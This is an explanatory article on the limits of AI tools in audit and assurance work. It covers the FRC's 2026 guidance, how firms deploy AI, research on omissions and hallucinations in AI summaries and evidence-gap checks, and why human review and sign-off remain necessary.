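# AI assistance in audit and assurance: its limits, the checking of drafted conclusions, and human sign-off

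## How an assurance engagement works and where AI tools enter it

In an assurance engagement, an independent assessor gathers evidence, measures a subject against criteria, and states a conclusion for others to rely on. A familiar example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Specialists assess the security of cloud services in much the same way, and Illinois will soon require yearly audits of large AI developers. Internal auditors use most of the same method, but they work for the organisation they examine. Their independence comes from reporting to its board rather than to the managers whose work they test. Assessors have begun to use AI tools to summarise what an engagement covers, find missing evidence, and draft the reasoning that leads to a conclusion. Such a draft can read as finished work before anyone has established that it is true, so what a tool may safely do depends on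 the purpose of each ordinary step in the engagement.

### Parties, criteria and levels of assurance

An engagement normally involves three parties. The responsible party prepares or runs the subject of the examination, as directors prepare accounts or managers run a data centre. The users, such as shareholders, lenders or customers, rely on the report. They usually cannot inspect the subject themselves, and the responsible party has an interest in a good result, so the third party, the assessor, examines the subject for the users.

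The assessor needs criteria, because claims such as "the accounts are fair" or "the service is secure" mean little without a standard to measure them against. The criteria are an accounting framework in a financial audit, a published set of requirements in a security assessment, and often the organisation's own policies in an internal audit. Evidence is the information the assessor uses to compare the subject with the criteria, such as documents, system records, observations and answers to questions. It has to be relevant and reliable as well as plentiful. A log that the assessor extracts from a system is stronger evidence than a manager's statement that the system works.

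Assessors offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, the level given by an audit of annual accounts, is high but short of certainty. It supports a positive statement, such as that the accounts give a true and fair view. Limited assurance takes less work, much of it enquiry and analysis, and supports a more guarded conclusion that nothing has come to the assessor's attention to suggest that the subject departs from the criteria. In its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), the UK regulator of auditors, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), leaves it to professional judgement how many errors a firm may tolerate in an AI tool, and notes that no audit gives absolute assurance.

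### One control, two questions

Much of the evidence in all these engagements concerns controls. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. In one common control, the personnel department notifies the IT department when an employee leaves, and IT disables the person's account within one working day. This is meant to prevent former employees from logging in.

Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if people carried it out as described. This control would not meet its objective if the personnel department sent notices only about employees, because contractors would then keep their accounts after leaving, even if the IT department acted on every notice. Operating effectiveness is whether people carried out the control as described throughout the period. To test this, the assessor obtains a list of everyone who left during the year,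 say 300 people. This list is the population, the set of all items to which the conclusion applies. The assessor draws a sample of 25 and compares each leaving date with the time at which the system recorded the account as disabled. An account that stayed open for nine days after its user left is a deviation, a tested item for which the control did not work as described.

The questions of design and operation call for different evidence. An assessor who reads the policy and follows one departure from start to finish learns a good deal about the control's design but almost nothing about how the other 299 departures were handled. A Type 1 report on a service provider's controls covers their design at a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period. If an AI tool has received only the policy, its draft cannot support a conclusion about operation, even if the draft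 is well written.

### From scope to locked file

The engagement begins with acceptance and scope, when the assessor confirms that the team is independent and competent and agrees with the client on the subject, the period, the criteria and the level of assurance. The team then assesses risk. It reads minutes, contracts, policies and last year's file, interviews people, and decides where a failure would matter most. It uses this assessment to plan its procedures.

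The team then gathers evidence and records each procedure in a workpaper, which states what someone did, the evidence they used and the result. The team also looks for evidence gaps, where evidence needed for the conclusion is missing from the file or is unreliable, irrelevant or outdated. For example, a list of leavers that stops in October leaves a gap if the period runs to December. Once the tests are complete, the team evaluates the results. One late account may be a slip or a sign of a wider failure, and the team may have to test more to find out which. The team writes the conclusion and the reasoning behind it only after this evaluation. After review, sign-off and the report, the firm locks the file within a deadline, and later changes are either barred or allowed only as dated, attributed additions.

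Four roles recur across assurance engagements. The preparer performs a procedure and writes the workpaper. A reviewer, usually more experienced, checks the workpaper against the evidence and raises questions that the preparer must answer. The lead assessor, called the engagement partner in a financial audit, directs the work and signs the conclusion. In audits of listed companies and some other engagements, an independent quality reviewer from outside the team also examines the most significant judgements before the report is issued. On a small security assessment, one person may fill more than one of these roles, but nobody can usefully review their own workpaper.

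An AI tool takes over part of the preparer's work, but a person still has to act as preparer, choosing what the tool receives and taking responsibility for what goes into the file. The firm and the engagement partner remain fully responsible for audit quality, according to the at-a-glance summary of the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*. The tools do change how people learn the job. In *Audit's not-so-secret agents* (August 2026), the business journalist Christopher Alkan reports that Marc Welters, who chairs Norea, the Dutch professional body for IT auditors, expects junior staff to judge machine-generated findings instead of performing reconciliations and document reviews themselves. Juniors would then become reviewers without first having worked as preparers.

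Audits of AI developers go through the same stages, with a statute or the developer's own safety framework as the criteria. Illinois Senate Bill 315 became law in July 2026 as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm commentary in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From January 1, 2028, developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million must retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The audit report must assess internal controls, describe the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must open all materials reasonably necessary for the audit but may forbid the auditor to copy or remove them, which could keep much of the evidence out of any AI tool the auditor runs elsewhere.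 The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names none. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports the trade group TechNet's objection that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". California's AB 1405 is also law but not yet in operation. The bill record in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the Secretary of State chaptered it on September 9, 2026, and that the state must open a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. As of late November, no federal statute overrode either law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).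 A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on third-party auditing, though one of its two sponsors has since proposed to let stricter state laws stand.

### Generative and agentic tools

The FRC distinguishes between generative and agentic tools. A generative tool produces content in response to a prompt, using patterns learned from large sets of training data. For audit purposes, this means a large language model (LLM), alone or with other software around it. An agentic tool pursues a goal across several steps, with some freedom to decide how, and without instructions from a person at each step. An auditor testing the leaver control might ask a generative tool to summarise the access policy, then read the summary and decide what to ask next. An agentic tool given the goal of testing the control might request the list of leavers, draw a sample, fetch the logs, compare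 the dates and write the workpaper.

Generative and agentic tools differ in the role of the human in the loop, the person who directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs while it is in use. With a generative tool, the person prompts each action and can review each result. With an agentic tool, the person may set the goal and then step in only at control points, such as when an intermediate result is ready or the system needs permission to act. Giving the system more freedom makes it more flexible and often riskier.

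Many tools fall between the two. In one of the FRC's worked examples, set in a hypothetical firm, an LLM extracts and evaluates the terms in each sales contract that may signal a risk of misstated revenue. A separate component then scores each contract, and the auditor tests a sample made up of those above a threshold. The tool can refer a doubtful clause to a person, so it has some agency, but people designed every step of the workflow. The model in such a system may serve as researcher, reasoner, writer, summariser or critic. In an agentic system it may also serve as orchestrator, proposing which component does what. One model can fill several of these roles, which correspond roughly to the stages of an engagement. Summarising belongs mostly to scope and risk assessment, research to the search for evidence, and reasoning and writing to the draft conclusion.

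### What firms have deployed

Most public information about the use of AI in audits comes from the firms themselves. EY (2026) announced in an April press release that it was putting agents into Canvas, the platform on which 130,000 of its staff carry out 160,000 audits. It claimed that AI was now embedded "in all phases of the audit" and said it expected the agents to support all audit activities by 2028. Paul Goodhew, who leads innovation in EY's assurance practice, later gave Alkan a more modest account. He said the agents can help assign tasks, raise review notes, start requests to clients and answer questions about an engagement with source references. By August, EY's agents were mainly coordinating the audit. Agents for gathering evidence and writing workpapers, the work that matters most for a conclusion, were due later in 2026.

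KPMG has moved from agents that perform individual tasks towards agents that coordinate others. Accounting Today reported in April 2025 that the firm was releasing agents to check expenses against supporting documents, search for unrecorded liabilities and examine accrued expenses. A year later, the firm said it would pilot orchestration agents, which choose and launch other agents, as soon as that summer. According to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026), they will first be used to audit physical assets and test revenue processes. KPMG's undated web page *You can expect more from your audit with AI* reports that more than 95,000 audit professionals use the firm's AI platform and mentions a library of certified prompts.

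Bloomberg Law's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* reports that PwC says it has an automated planning tool, which pulls in records from the previous audit and updates the client's risks, and other agents that support the testing of controls. PwC has also promised an end-to-end audit process with AI built in for calendar 2026 audits. Deloitte launched an agentic platform, Zora, in 2025. None of these figures measures how often a tool drafts a conclusion or how often the draft is right, and the number of staff with access to a platform doesn't show how many audits depend on it.

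The FRC lists current and potential uses of AI: matching supporting documents to samples, checking the arithmetic of financial statements, summarising minutes, translating, answering staff queries, sorting contracts by risk, and automating certain procedures. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, Daniel Clark, chair of its technology faculty board, says that most AI in audit arrives as a feature added to an existing product. His colleague Ian Pay adds that smaller firms lack their own technology and methodology teams and rely heavily on vendors. A small firm may therefore be using a model that nobody in the firm chose or tested.

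### Three risks to audit quality

The FRC published its guidance on March 30, 2026, and called it the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the document as codifying good practice rather than responding to identified deficiencies. The guidance sorts the risks to audit quality by where the fault lies. Its categories concern financial audit, but they also apply well to other engagements.

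Output is deficient when the tool produces something faulty, either because the system performs badly or because someone has given it poor instructions or information. In the FRC's example, a user prompts a tool to compare each control with set criteria and combine the results, but not to look for weaknesses that several controls share, and the overall evaluation is too favourable. This could happen with the leaver control if account removal, building passes and the quarterly access review all depend on the same list from the personnel department. A tool that rates them one at a time may report that all three are sound, even though an incomplete list would make all three fail.

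Misuse of output happens when a person draws the wrong conclusion from sound output. For example, an auditor might use a tool that finds leases in contracts and summarises the relevant clauses. If the auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contract, they won't look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. Clark regards this as the trickiest of the FRC's categories, because training has to cover professional scepticism as well as the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it enough, makes the problem worse.

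A non-compliant methodology is a fault in the firm's own rules, so the audit fails to meet auditing standards even though the tool works and staff follow the instructions. This risk deserves more attention because it affects the main benefit that firms promise from AI. KPMG's head of audit innovation, Sebastian Stöckle, told Alkan that the firm is moving to the "analysis of entire data populations instead of sampling". But a tool that covers a whole population may establish less about each item. For example, it might read all 300 leaver tickets and mark each one "closed on time" from the wording of the ticket, where an auditor would have checked 25 against the system log. The 300 weak results are not obviously better than the 25 strong ones, and the FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare their persuasiveness in numbers. A methodology that treats coverage as proof would overstate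 the assurance obtained.

The FRC names five kinds of deficient output that LLMs produce. The examples below are invented and all concern the leaver control.

| Output deficiency | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Information that the model has made up | The draft cites an approval by the IT manager that appears nowhere in the file |
| Omission | The absence of information that belongs in the output | A summary of the access policy leaves out the clause that exempts contractors |
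| Distortion | A false picture of the meaning, emphasis or implications of information | The policy sets one day as a target, and the summary presents it as a strict limit |
| Faulty reasoning | An argument or conclusion that is illogical or lacks support | The draft infers from a well-written policy that the control operated all year |
| Inconsistency | A conflict within the output, or with earlier output, for no stated reason | The results show one deviation and the conclusion says there were none |

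Of these defects, omissions are the hardest to find. A reviewer can look up a cited approval and discover that it does not exist, and can spot a contradiction by reading the text alone. But if the summary of the access policy omits contractors, a reviewer who reads only the summary has no reason to think about them.

In an agentic system, any of the five can also spread from one component to the next, because each component's output becomes the next one's input, and a small error may grow at each step. The FRC describes how the goal itself can gradually change as the system compresses earlier text, including the original instruction, to fit the limited amount a model can consider at once. A request to test whether accounts were disabled within one working day could become a request to test whether they were disabled at all, and every later step might then correctly carry out the wrong test.

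## Summarising scope and source documents

The scope statement defines what an engagement's conclusion will cover. It lists the entity, the systems and locations, the period, the criteria and the agreed exclusions. A financial auditor finds most of these facts in the engagement letter and the audit plan, a security assessor in the description of the system and its boundary, and an internal auditor in the terms of reference. Auditors and assessors now use AI tools to summarise these documents, along with the contracts, minutes and policies that explain them.

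An error in the scope can invalidate later work that is itself correct. Suppose the company with the leaver control bought a subsidiary in June, and 40 people have left the subsidiary since then. The AI summary of the scope omits the subsidiary, so the auditor requests a list of leavers from the parent company alone and receives 300 names. The auditor samples 25, compares their dates with the system log and finds no deviations. The comparisons are correct, but the conclusion cannot extend to the subsidiary because its 40 leavers were not on the list. Testing all 300 names would not change that. Nothing in the file looks wrong, because the list, the sample and the conclusion all match the mistaken scope.

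Other scope errors do similar damage. If last year's policy allowed three days to disable an account and this year's allows one, an auditor using the old criteria would pass an account that was disabled after two days. If a summary leaves out an exclusion, the report may give assurance over a system that nobody tested.

Tests of AI on audit work can skip the scoping stage. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) contains six synthetic audit engagements averaging 179 files each. The AI agents receive the audit plan and the assessed risks, and templates specify the procedures, so the scores measure work within a scope that people have already set.

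### How a summarising tool works

The FRC's first worked example is a tool that summarises board minutes for the auditor's risk assessment. It combines an LLM with a component that splits and indexes the minutes, another that supplies prewritten prompts, and a user interface.

The tool first splits the minutes into segments and gives each an identifier that stays the same through every later step, such as "June-4" for item 4 of the June meeting. The LLM then summarises each meeting separately. The prompts describe the matters that may interest an auditor and give examples of the finished output. They instruct the model to follow the headings in the minutes, include a matter when its relevance is uncertain, add nothing from outside the minutes, and cite the identifier behind each part of the summary. The prompts need this detail because, as the FRC warns, a bare request to summarise a complex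 document may shorten every part by a similar amount, even though some parts matter far more to the audit.

Next, the auditor puts the minutes of the whole period into a single prompt and asks the model for themes that no one meeting reveals. In February, for example, a board might approve moving payroll to an outside provider, then hear in June that the provider's reports are late and agree in October to compensate staff for wrong payments. Each item looks routine alone, but together they suggest a control problem at the provider. This step uses the minutes themselves, so a point left out of the June summary can still contribute to a theme. It also means the firm needs a model whose context window (the amount of text it can process at once) can hold all the minutes.

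The last step combines the meeting summaries and the themes into one document. It works only from those outputs, so a point missing from both cannot reappear. The FRC notes that meaning can also shift between steps, even when each component works as intended. A decision to sell a factory "if financing is available" might become an "expected sale" in the meeting summary and a "planned disposal" in the final document.

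Dividing the work gives the model less to handle at each step, which reduces the risk of omission and distortion. Requiring a citation for every statement makes the model less likely to invent statements and lets the auditor go straight to the source passage. The firm also allows the model enough output length to avoid oversimplifying, and tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors before releasing it.

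### Why the auditor still reads the minutes

Even with these precautions, the hypothetical firm requires the auditor to read the minutes and confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The auditor studies the cited passages more closely wherever the summary conflicts with their understanding of the company or affects the risk assessment. The firm suggests assigning this review to a team member who knows the company well enough. The audit file records that the team used the tool, how its output informed further work, and what the team concluded about the minutes.

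The FRC does consider letting the auditor skip the reading, since a more complex system might, in theory, produce summaries good enough to allow it. The hypothetical firm rejects this option because it doubts that current models could reach that quality consistently, and it judges human reading to be the more efficient way to gain confidence. The firm would have tolerated fewer defects in testing if nobody were going to read the originals. In the contract-scoring example, auditors need not check the classification of each contract, but they later test the selected contracts in detail, whereas no comparable test follows the summary of the minutes.

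An auditor who reads the minutes, the summary and the cited passages reads more than before, so the tool may not save time. The FRC says the summary lets the auditor concentrate on the most relevant areas and may bring up insights the auditor would have missed. On this view, the auditor reads everything once and spends the remaining time on the payroll items rather than on routine approvals. The FRC's example gives no figure for hours saved. Any gain would have to come from better-directed follow-up, because the first reading takes as long as before.

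Pilot studies of summarising medical records, where doctors face a similar mass of documents, have had mixed results. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians often finished their reviews more efficiently, without losing accuracy, when they used summaries built from a fixed list of items and linked to the source notes. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* found no clear fall in mental workload with a tool based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%.

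The claim about missed insights has better support. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared answers about research papers from models and experts. GPT-5 left out 67 pieces of information that the experts had included, but it also supplied 62 that the papers supported and the experts had not mentioned. The two sets of answers together therefore contained more than either set alone, which is a reason for the auditor to read the minutes as well as the summary.

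### How accurate summaries of long documents are

The best recent measurements of errors in AI summaries come from law, medicine and investment research. None of these studies used scope statements or board minutes, but the documents were long and the readers were professionals with decisions to make. In most of the studies, the summaries left out information more often than they invented it.

Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, had 12 models summarise 100 US civil rights cases and compared the results with legal experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 items. The cases ran from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens (fragments of text that are, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.6 for precision, roughly the percentage of its checklist details that matched the experts', and 55.3 for recall, roughly the percentage of the experts' details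 that it included. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three items about settlements. Settlement terms appeared in only 8 of the 100 cases, usually near the end of the documents. An exclusion in a scope statement may be equally rare and equally easy for a model to miss.

The same study offers some support for the stepwise design in the FRC's example. When Dou and colleagues had models work through the documents in chunks and update the checklist after each one, recall was 28 points higher than the average for summaries from the top five models. But wrong entries also persisted from chunk to chunk, and overall accuracy fell. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

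Omissions also outnumber hallucinations in medicine. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on a chart-summary tool already in use. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) count 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations flagged in those comments. One error described a patient's heart-valve disease as "severe" where the record had "moderate". Lin and colleagues then built a detector for omissions and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its ten strongest candidates for each summary, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. The true number of omissions could be higher, since the clinicians judged only those candidates.

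Human summaries have faults too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, raters preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases and found inaccuracies in both AI and clinician summaries. An assessor who asks a junior colleague for a summary instead of using AI still has to check it.

Omitting a qualification can change what a reader concludes even if every remaining sentence is true. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested this on 300 management discussions from large US companies' quarterly filings. They had GPT-5.4-mini reduce each text to about 4% of its length. Two other models then judged the company's prospects as poor, neutral or good, once from the full text and once from the summary. The judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings, compared with 7.0% when the models read the full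 text again. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Restoring the missing context reversed 37% of the changed judgements, while restoring the same number of random or routine facts reversed 16–19%. Telling the summarising model to keep qualifications with the facts they qualify lowered the rate of changed judgements to 21.2%.

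The readers in that experiment were models, and the task concerned forecasts of a company's prospects rather than audit judgements. The loss of qualifications still matters to assessors, because scope documents depend on words such as "except" and "until". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found the same pattern when it compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, all now old, with the original texts. In 26–73% of cases, three of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals supported, even when instructed to be accurate.

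Many documents can also contain an error even when few of their statements are wrong. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos from company filings, then used an automated checker to compare 77,272 claims with those filings. The filings contradicted between 1.17% and 1.77% of each agent's claims, but 37–41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If each of *n* claims has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 50 claims at 1.2% each, this is about 45%.

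Codex, an agent running GPT-5.5, also wrongly stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure. Its Home Depot memo made this error in three sections about a sales growth figure, which the earnings release gave as 0.8%. An assessor may find this more harmful than leaving the figure out, because it gives them a reason to stop looking. Human reviewers checked 200 of the contradictions and confirmed 188. The preprint leaves blank the results of its check on claims marked as verified, so the number of errors the checker missed is unknown.

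### What a citation can and cannot show

A citation makes a statement in a summary quick to check. If the summary gives "June-4" as the source for the late payroll reports, the auditor can open that item and compare the wording. Doing so catches most inventions and many distortions, but the citation itself can be false. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted four random passages in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check the table against the sources. The model accepted three of the passages and cited specific page numbers for two of them, although the documents did not contain those passages.

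Even perfect citations lead only to passages that the model used. If a summary never mentions a subsidiary, it has no citation about the subsidiary to follow. *LOOMSUM* (2026) uses "grounded omission" for text that the source fully supports but that misses the important claims. In one of its cases, three summarising methods returned accurate statements about monetary policy and money markets but left out all four claims about foreign exchange that the reference summary emphasised. An auditor could have followed every citation in those summaries without discovering the omission.

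As a partial remedy, a firm could have the tool use the index to list every segment that no sentence in the summary cites, and have the auditor read those segments first. This would expose a passage missing entirely from the summary, but not an exception left out when the summary cites the passage containing it.

Automated checks for omissions are still weak. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested several on 80 pairs of summaries that differed only in whether they included a particular fact. The best existing checker scored 0.640, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own method alters the fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the unchanged summary. It scored 0.764–0.825, but only 0.591–0.624 after an adjustment for its sensitivity to changes in wording alone. It also requires someone to specify the fact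 in advance, and an auditor who already knows which exclusion to look for can search the summary for it.

Lin and colleagues' detector avoids this problem by learning what matters from clinicians' past summaries of 5,000 hospital stays. An audit firm would need a comparable archive, and a detector trained on past files might still miss a kind of transaction that the company had never made. Asking a general model to judge the summary is not a safe substitute. In a court case from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that kept the ruling but dropped legally essential parts of the reasoning.

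### Scope facts to confirm against the originals

The FRC suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view and compare the tool's output with it. For scope, the assessor can do this by writing down four kinds of fact from the original documents before opening the summary.

Exclusions come first, because they are short and often appear only once. The assessor should read them in the signed engagement letter or system description, including any schedules and amendments. The assessor should also copy the exact wording, because "excludes the Leeds warehouse" and "excludes stock held at the Leeds warehouse" lead to different work.

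The assessor takes the period's start and end dates from the signed document and compares them with the dates each main source covers. A log that begins in February or a policy that took effect in July may be accurate and still not cover the whole period. For a Type 1 report on a service provider, the assessor confirms the single date the report applies to.

Outsourced services are easy to miss because the relevant facts are spread across contracts, minutes and the provider's assurance report. For each service that affects the subject, such as payroll or cloud hosting, the assessor establishes who operates the controls and whether those controls are in scope. If the team intends to rely on the provider's report, someone must check the report itself to see which services, locations and dates it covers. The provider may also use subcontractors whose controls the report leaves out.

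The FRC gives the example of an auditor who uploads a memo from the previous year as background. Some of its facts are out of date, so the tool prioritises the wrong information and its output omits important considerations. To identify changes since last year, the assessor should therefore compare the current list of entities, systems, locations and providers with last year's, using the original documents for both, and ask management about acquisitions, disposals, system replacements and reorganisations. In the leaver example, either step would have revealed the subsidiary before anyone requested the list of 300 names.

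## Finding evidence and reporting gaps

After settling the scope, the team lists the evidence that each conclusion will need, and the client starts to upload documents. In a security assessment, the list can run to several hundred items. Comparing it with the uploads is slow and dull, so it is an obvious job for an AI tool, which returns a list of gaps. A short list of gaps may mean only that the client uploaded a file under every heading, but the team can easily mistake it for a sign of strong evidence.

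### Enough evidence, of the right kind

The clearest definitions come from financial audit. Under *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) evidence standard for auditors of US public companies, evidence must be both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher, and less corroboration when the evidence is better. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance to the point at issue and its reliability. More evidence of the same poor kind doesn't help. If the IT manager says in ten emails that the accounts are closed, the auditor still has only the IT manager's word for it.

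The relevance of audit evidence depends on what the auditor's procedure tests, when it is performed and how detailed the evidence is. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable, independent source rather than an internal one, when auditors obtain it directly rather than through others, and when it is an original document rather than a scan or converted copy.

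An evidence gap can therefore take four forms, shown here for the leaver control.

| Gap | Example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The file has no system log for November | The log, or an explanation of why none exists |
| Outdated | The file holds last year's access policy, with its three-day limit | The policy in force during the period |
| Irrelevant | The records show when IT closed each ticket, not when the system disabled the account | The system's own record of the disabling |
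| Unreliable | The IT manager typed the disabling times into a spreadsheet from memory | Times that the assessor extracts from the system |

Outdated documents are strictly a kind of irrelevant document, since relevance depends partly on timing. They have their own row because a tool can often detect them from a date, and the client can usually fix the problem by sending another version. But age alone doesn't reliably show that a document is outdated. If this year's one-day limit took effect in July, last year's policy is the correct standard for everyone who left before then.

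A missing document can be hard to interpret. The client may have the November log and have forgotten to send it, in which case one email closes the gap. But perhaps nobody disabled any accounts in November, so there was no log to send. The gap would then be evidence that the control failed, and an assessor who treated it as a late document would be asking the client for something that never existed.

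### From a list of requirements to a list of gaps

When a tool matches evidence to requirements, the usefulness of its results depends largely on how the requirements are worded. A broad requirement such as "evidence that access is well managed" gives the tool little to look for. Someone who understands the control has to break it down into items that are either in the file or not, such as "the system's record of when access was disabled for each of the 25 sampled leavers".

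The tool then converts the uploaded files into text, which it splits and indexes much as the minutes tool does. For each requirement, it retrieves the passages closest in wording or meaning. An LLM compares those passages with the requirement, classifies it as met, partly met or unmet, and gives a reason with a reference to the file. The tool then lists the unmet requirements in a report, often with a draft request to the client.

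Any of these steps can produce a wrong result. A password-protected file may yield no text. A search for "termination" may miss a procedure that the client calls "offboarding". The model may also accept a passage because it contains the right words, such as a slide about quarterly access reviews planned to start next year. So when the report lists an item as "not found", the document may not exist, it may be in the upload folder but unread, or it may never have reached the tool because the client forbids copying.

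Under AS 1105, audit evidence includes information that contradicts management's claims, and auditors must resolve conflicts between sources. A tool that searches for support and stops at the first passage satisfying a requirement may miss an incident report that contradicts that passage. The assessor can ask for a second search for exceptions and failures, and should read both sets of results.

Some gaps are easier for a tool to find than others. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the security standards for organisations that handle payment card data, considers AI suitable for checking revision dates, the consistency of content and whether required items are present. Those checks deal mainly with missing and outdated evidence. The council reserves complex requirements and matters that depend on context for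 human assessors. The relevance and reliability of evidence are often among those matters, because a document seldom contains everything needed to judge them. For example, a spreadsheet of disabling times looks much the same whether a system exported it or the IT manager typed it.

The council also tells assessor companies to use AI only on the types of evidence they have tested and approved it for. A tool that handles written policies well may still mishandle firewall configurations.

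Language models have had particular trouble noticing omissions. In *Absence Bench*, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with pieces removed, and asked what was missing. The texts were number sequences, poems and proposed software changes, averaging only about 5,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, scored 69.6% on F1, a measure that falls both when a model overlooks missing pieces and when it names pieces that are still there. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text to one another, because a gap leaves nothing to attend to. The score is too old to show how well current models would do.

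A good list of requirements avoids part of this problem, because the tool looks for a named item and can report that it found nothing. The list helps less with a gap inside a document the tool has found. If a log has entries for every month except November, a simple script that counts entries by month will find the gap more reliably than a model reading the log.

### A documented example

According to its manual, the Control Assessment Agent from Modulos, an AI governance software company, produces a readiness score and a notice of any files it did not process. When the material is too long, the agent truncates the longest documents.

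The notice of unprocessed files is the first thing to read, because it affects how to interpret the other results. If the notice lists the November log, a reported gap for November may be false. The assessor should open each listed file or convert it to a format the agent can process, then run the assessment again.

Truncation is harder to handle because the agent has processed the document, but only part of it. The longest documents in a control's file are likely to be logs and full policy manuals. If truncation cuts off the end of a log in date order, the agent misses the last months of the year and may report a gap that isn't there. If it cuts off a policy's appendix, the agent may miss an exemption for contractors and so have no reason to report anything. An assessor can reduce the risk by leaving out files that the control doesn't need, but a person still needs to read the closing pages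 of the longest documents.

The readiness score can reflect only the material the agent has read. It also doesn't show what kind of gap lowered it. One control might lose marks for an old policy that the client can replace in a minute, and another for a log that nobody ever kept. The assessor needs the list of gaps to tell the two apart, and neither the list nor the score shows whether the control worked.

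### The gaps a tool leaves behind

In a hypothetical assessment, 30 of the 300 required items of evidence have gaps. The tool flags 27 of those 30, but it also flags 27 items that are in order, so half of its 54 flags are wrong.

The wrong flags take time but are easy to correct, since someone will check each one before the team sends its requests to the client. The three missed gaps are among the 246 items that the tool did not flag, and nothing in the report identifies them. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because the tool is right about 270 of the 300 items, or 90%, and a tool that flagged nothing would have the same accuracy.

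A natural precaution is to check some of the unflagged items at random. Suppose the assessor picks 30. That leaves 216 unchecked, and the check fails only if all three gaps are among them. The first gap is unchecked with probability 216/246. Given that, the second is unchecked with probability 215/245, and the third with probability 214/244. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore

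1 − (216/246 × 215/245 × 214/244) ≈ 0.32.

The assessor therefore finds nothing about two times in three, and may conclude that the tool missed nothing. The assessor needs 51 checks for an even chance of finding at least one of the three gaps and 155 for a 95% chance, and may still miss the others. Those 155 checks cover well over half of the items that the tool was supposed to handle.

A clean check of 30 items only roughly rules out very bad performance. If the tool had missed 20 gaps instead of three, a random check of 30 items would still find none of them about one time in 15. The random check is worth doing to guard against a tool that has broken down, but it is a poor way to find a few particular gaps.

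For those, the assessor does better to choose items deliberately. Sensible choices are items whose evidence was in truncated or unreadable files and items on which an important conclusion depends. AS 1105 allows auditors to select specific items in this way but does not let them project the results to the rest of the population. A clean result on the 20 riskiest items therefore applies only to those 20, and some of the checking has to be random if the assessor also wants to draw conclusions about the other 226.

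### Why a document on file is not a control in operation

Even if the tool and the assessor together find every gap in the file and the client fills them all, the controls may still have failed. A policy is evidence only of how a control was designed, and even a record that someone completed a task may show very little about how they did it.

In a quarterly access review, a manager goes through the list of user accounts and removes any that should no longer exist. If the file holds four signed and dated lists, one for each quarter, a matching tool would mark the requirement as met, even if the manager signed each list in ten seconds or worked from a list that left out the contractors.

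The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) is non-binding advice from the regulator's staff on auditing companies' internal controls. In its summary of the alert, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US audit firms, advises that checking for a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" about whether the control was effective. The auditor should look at how the reviewer identified and investigated differences, what information the reviewer used, how often the review was done, and whether the reviewer had the competence and authority to do it. For the access review, better evidence would be the manager's questions about particular accounts, the answers, and log entries showing that IT removed the accounts it should have.

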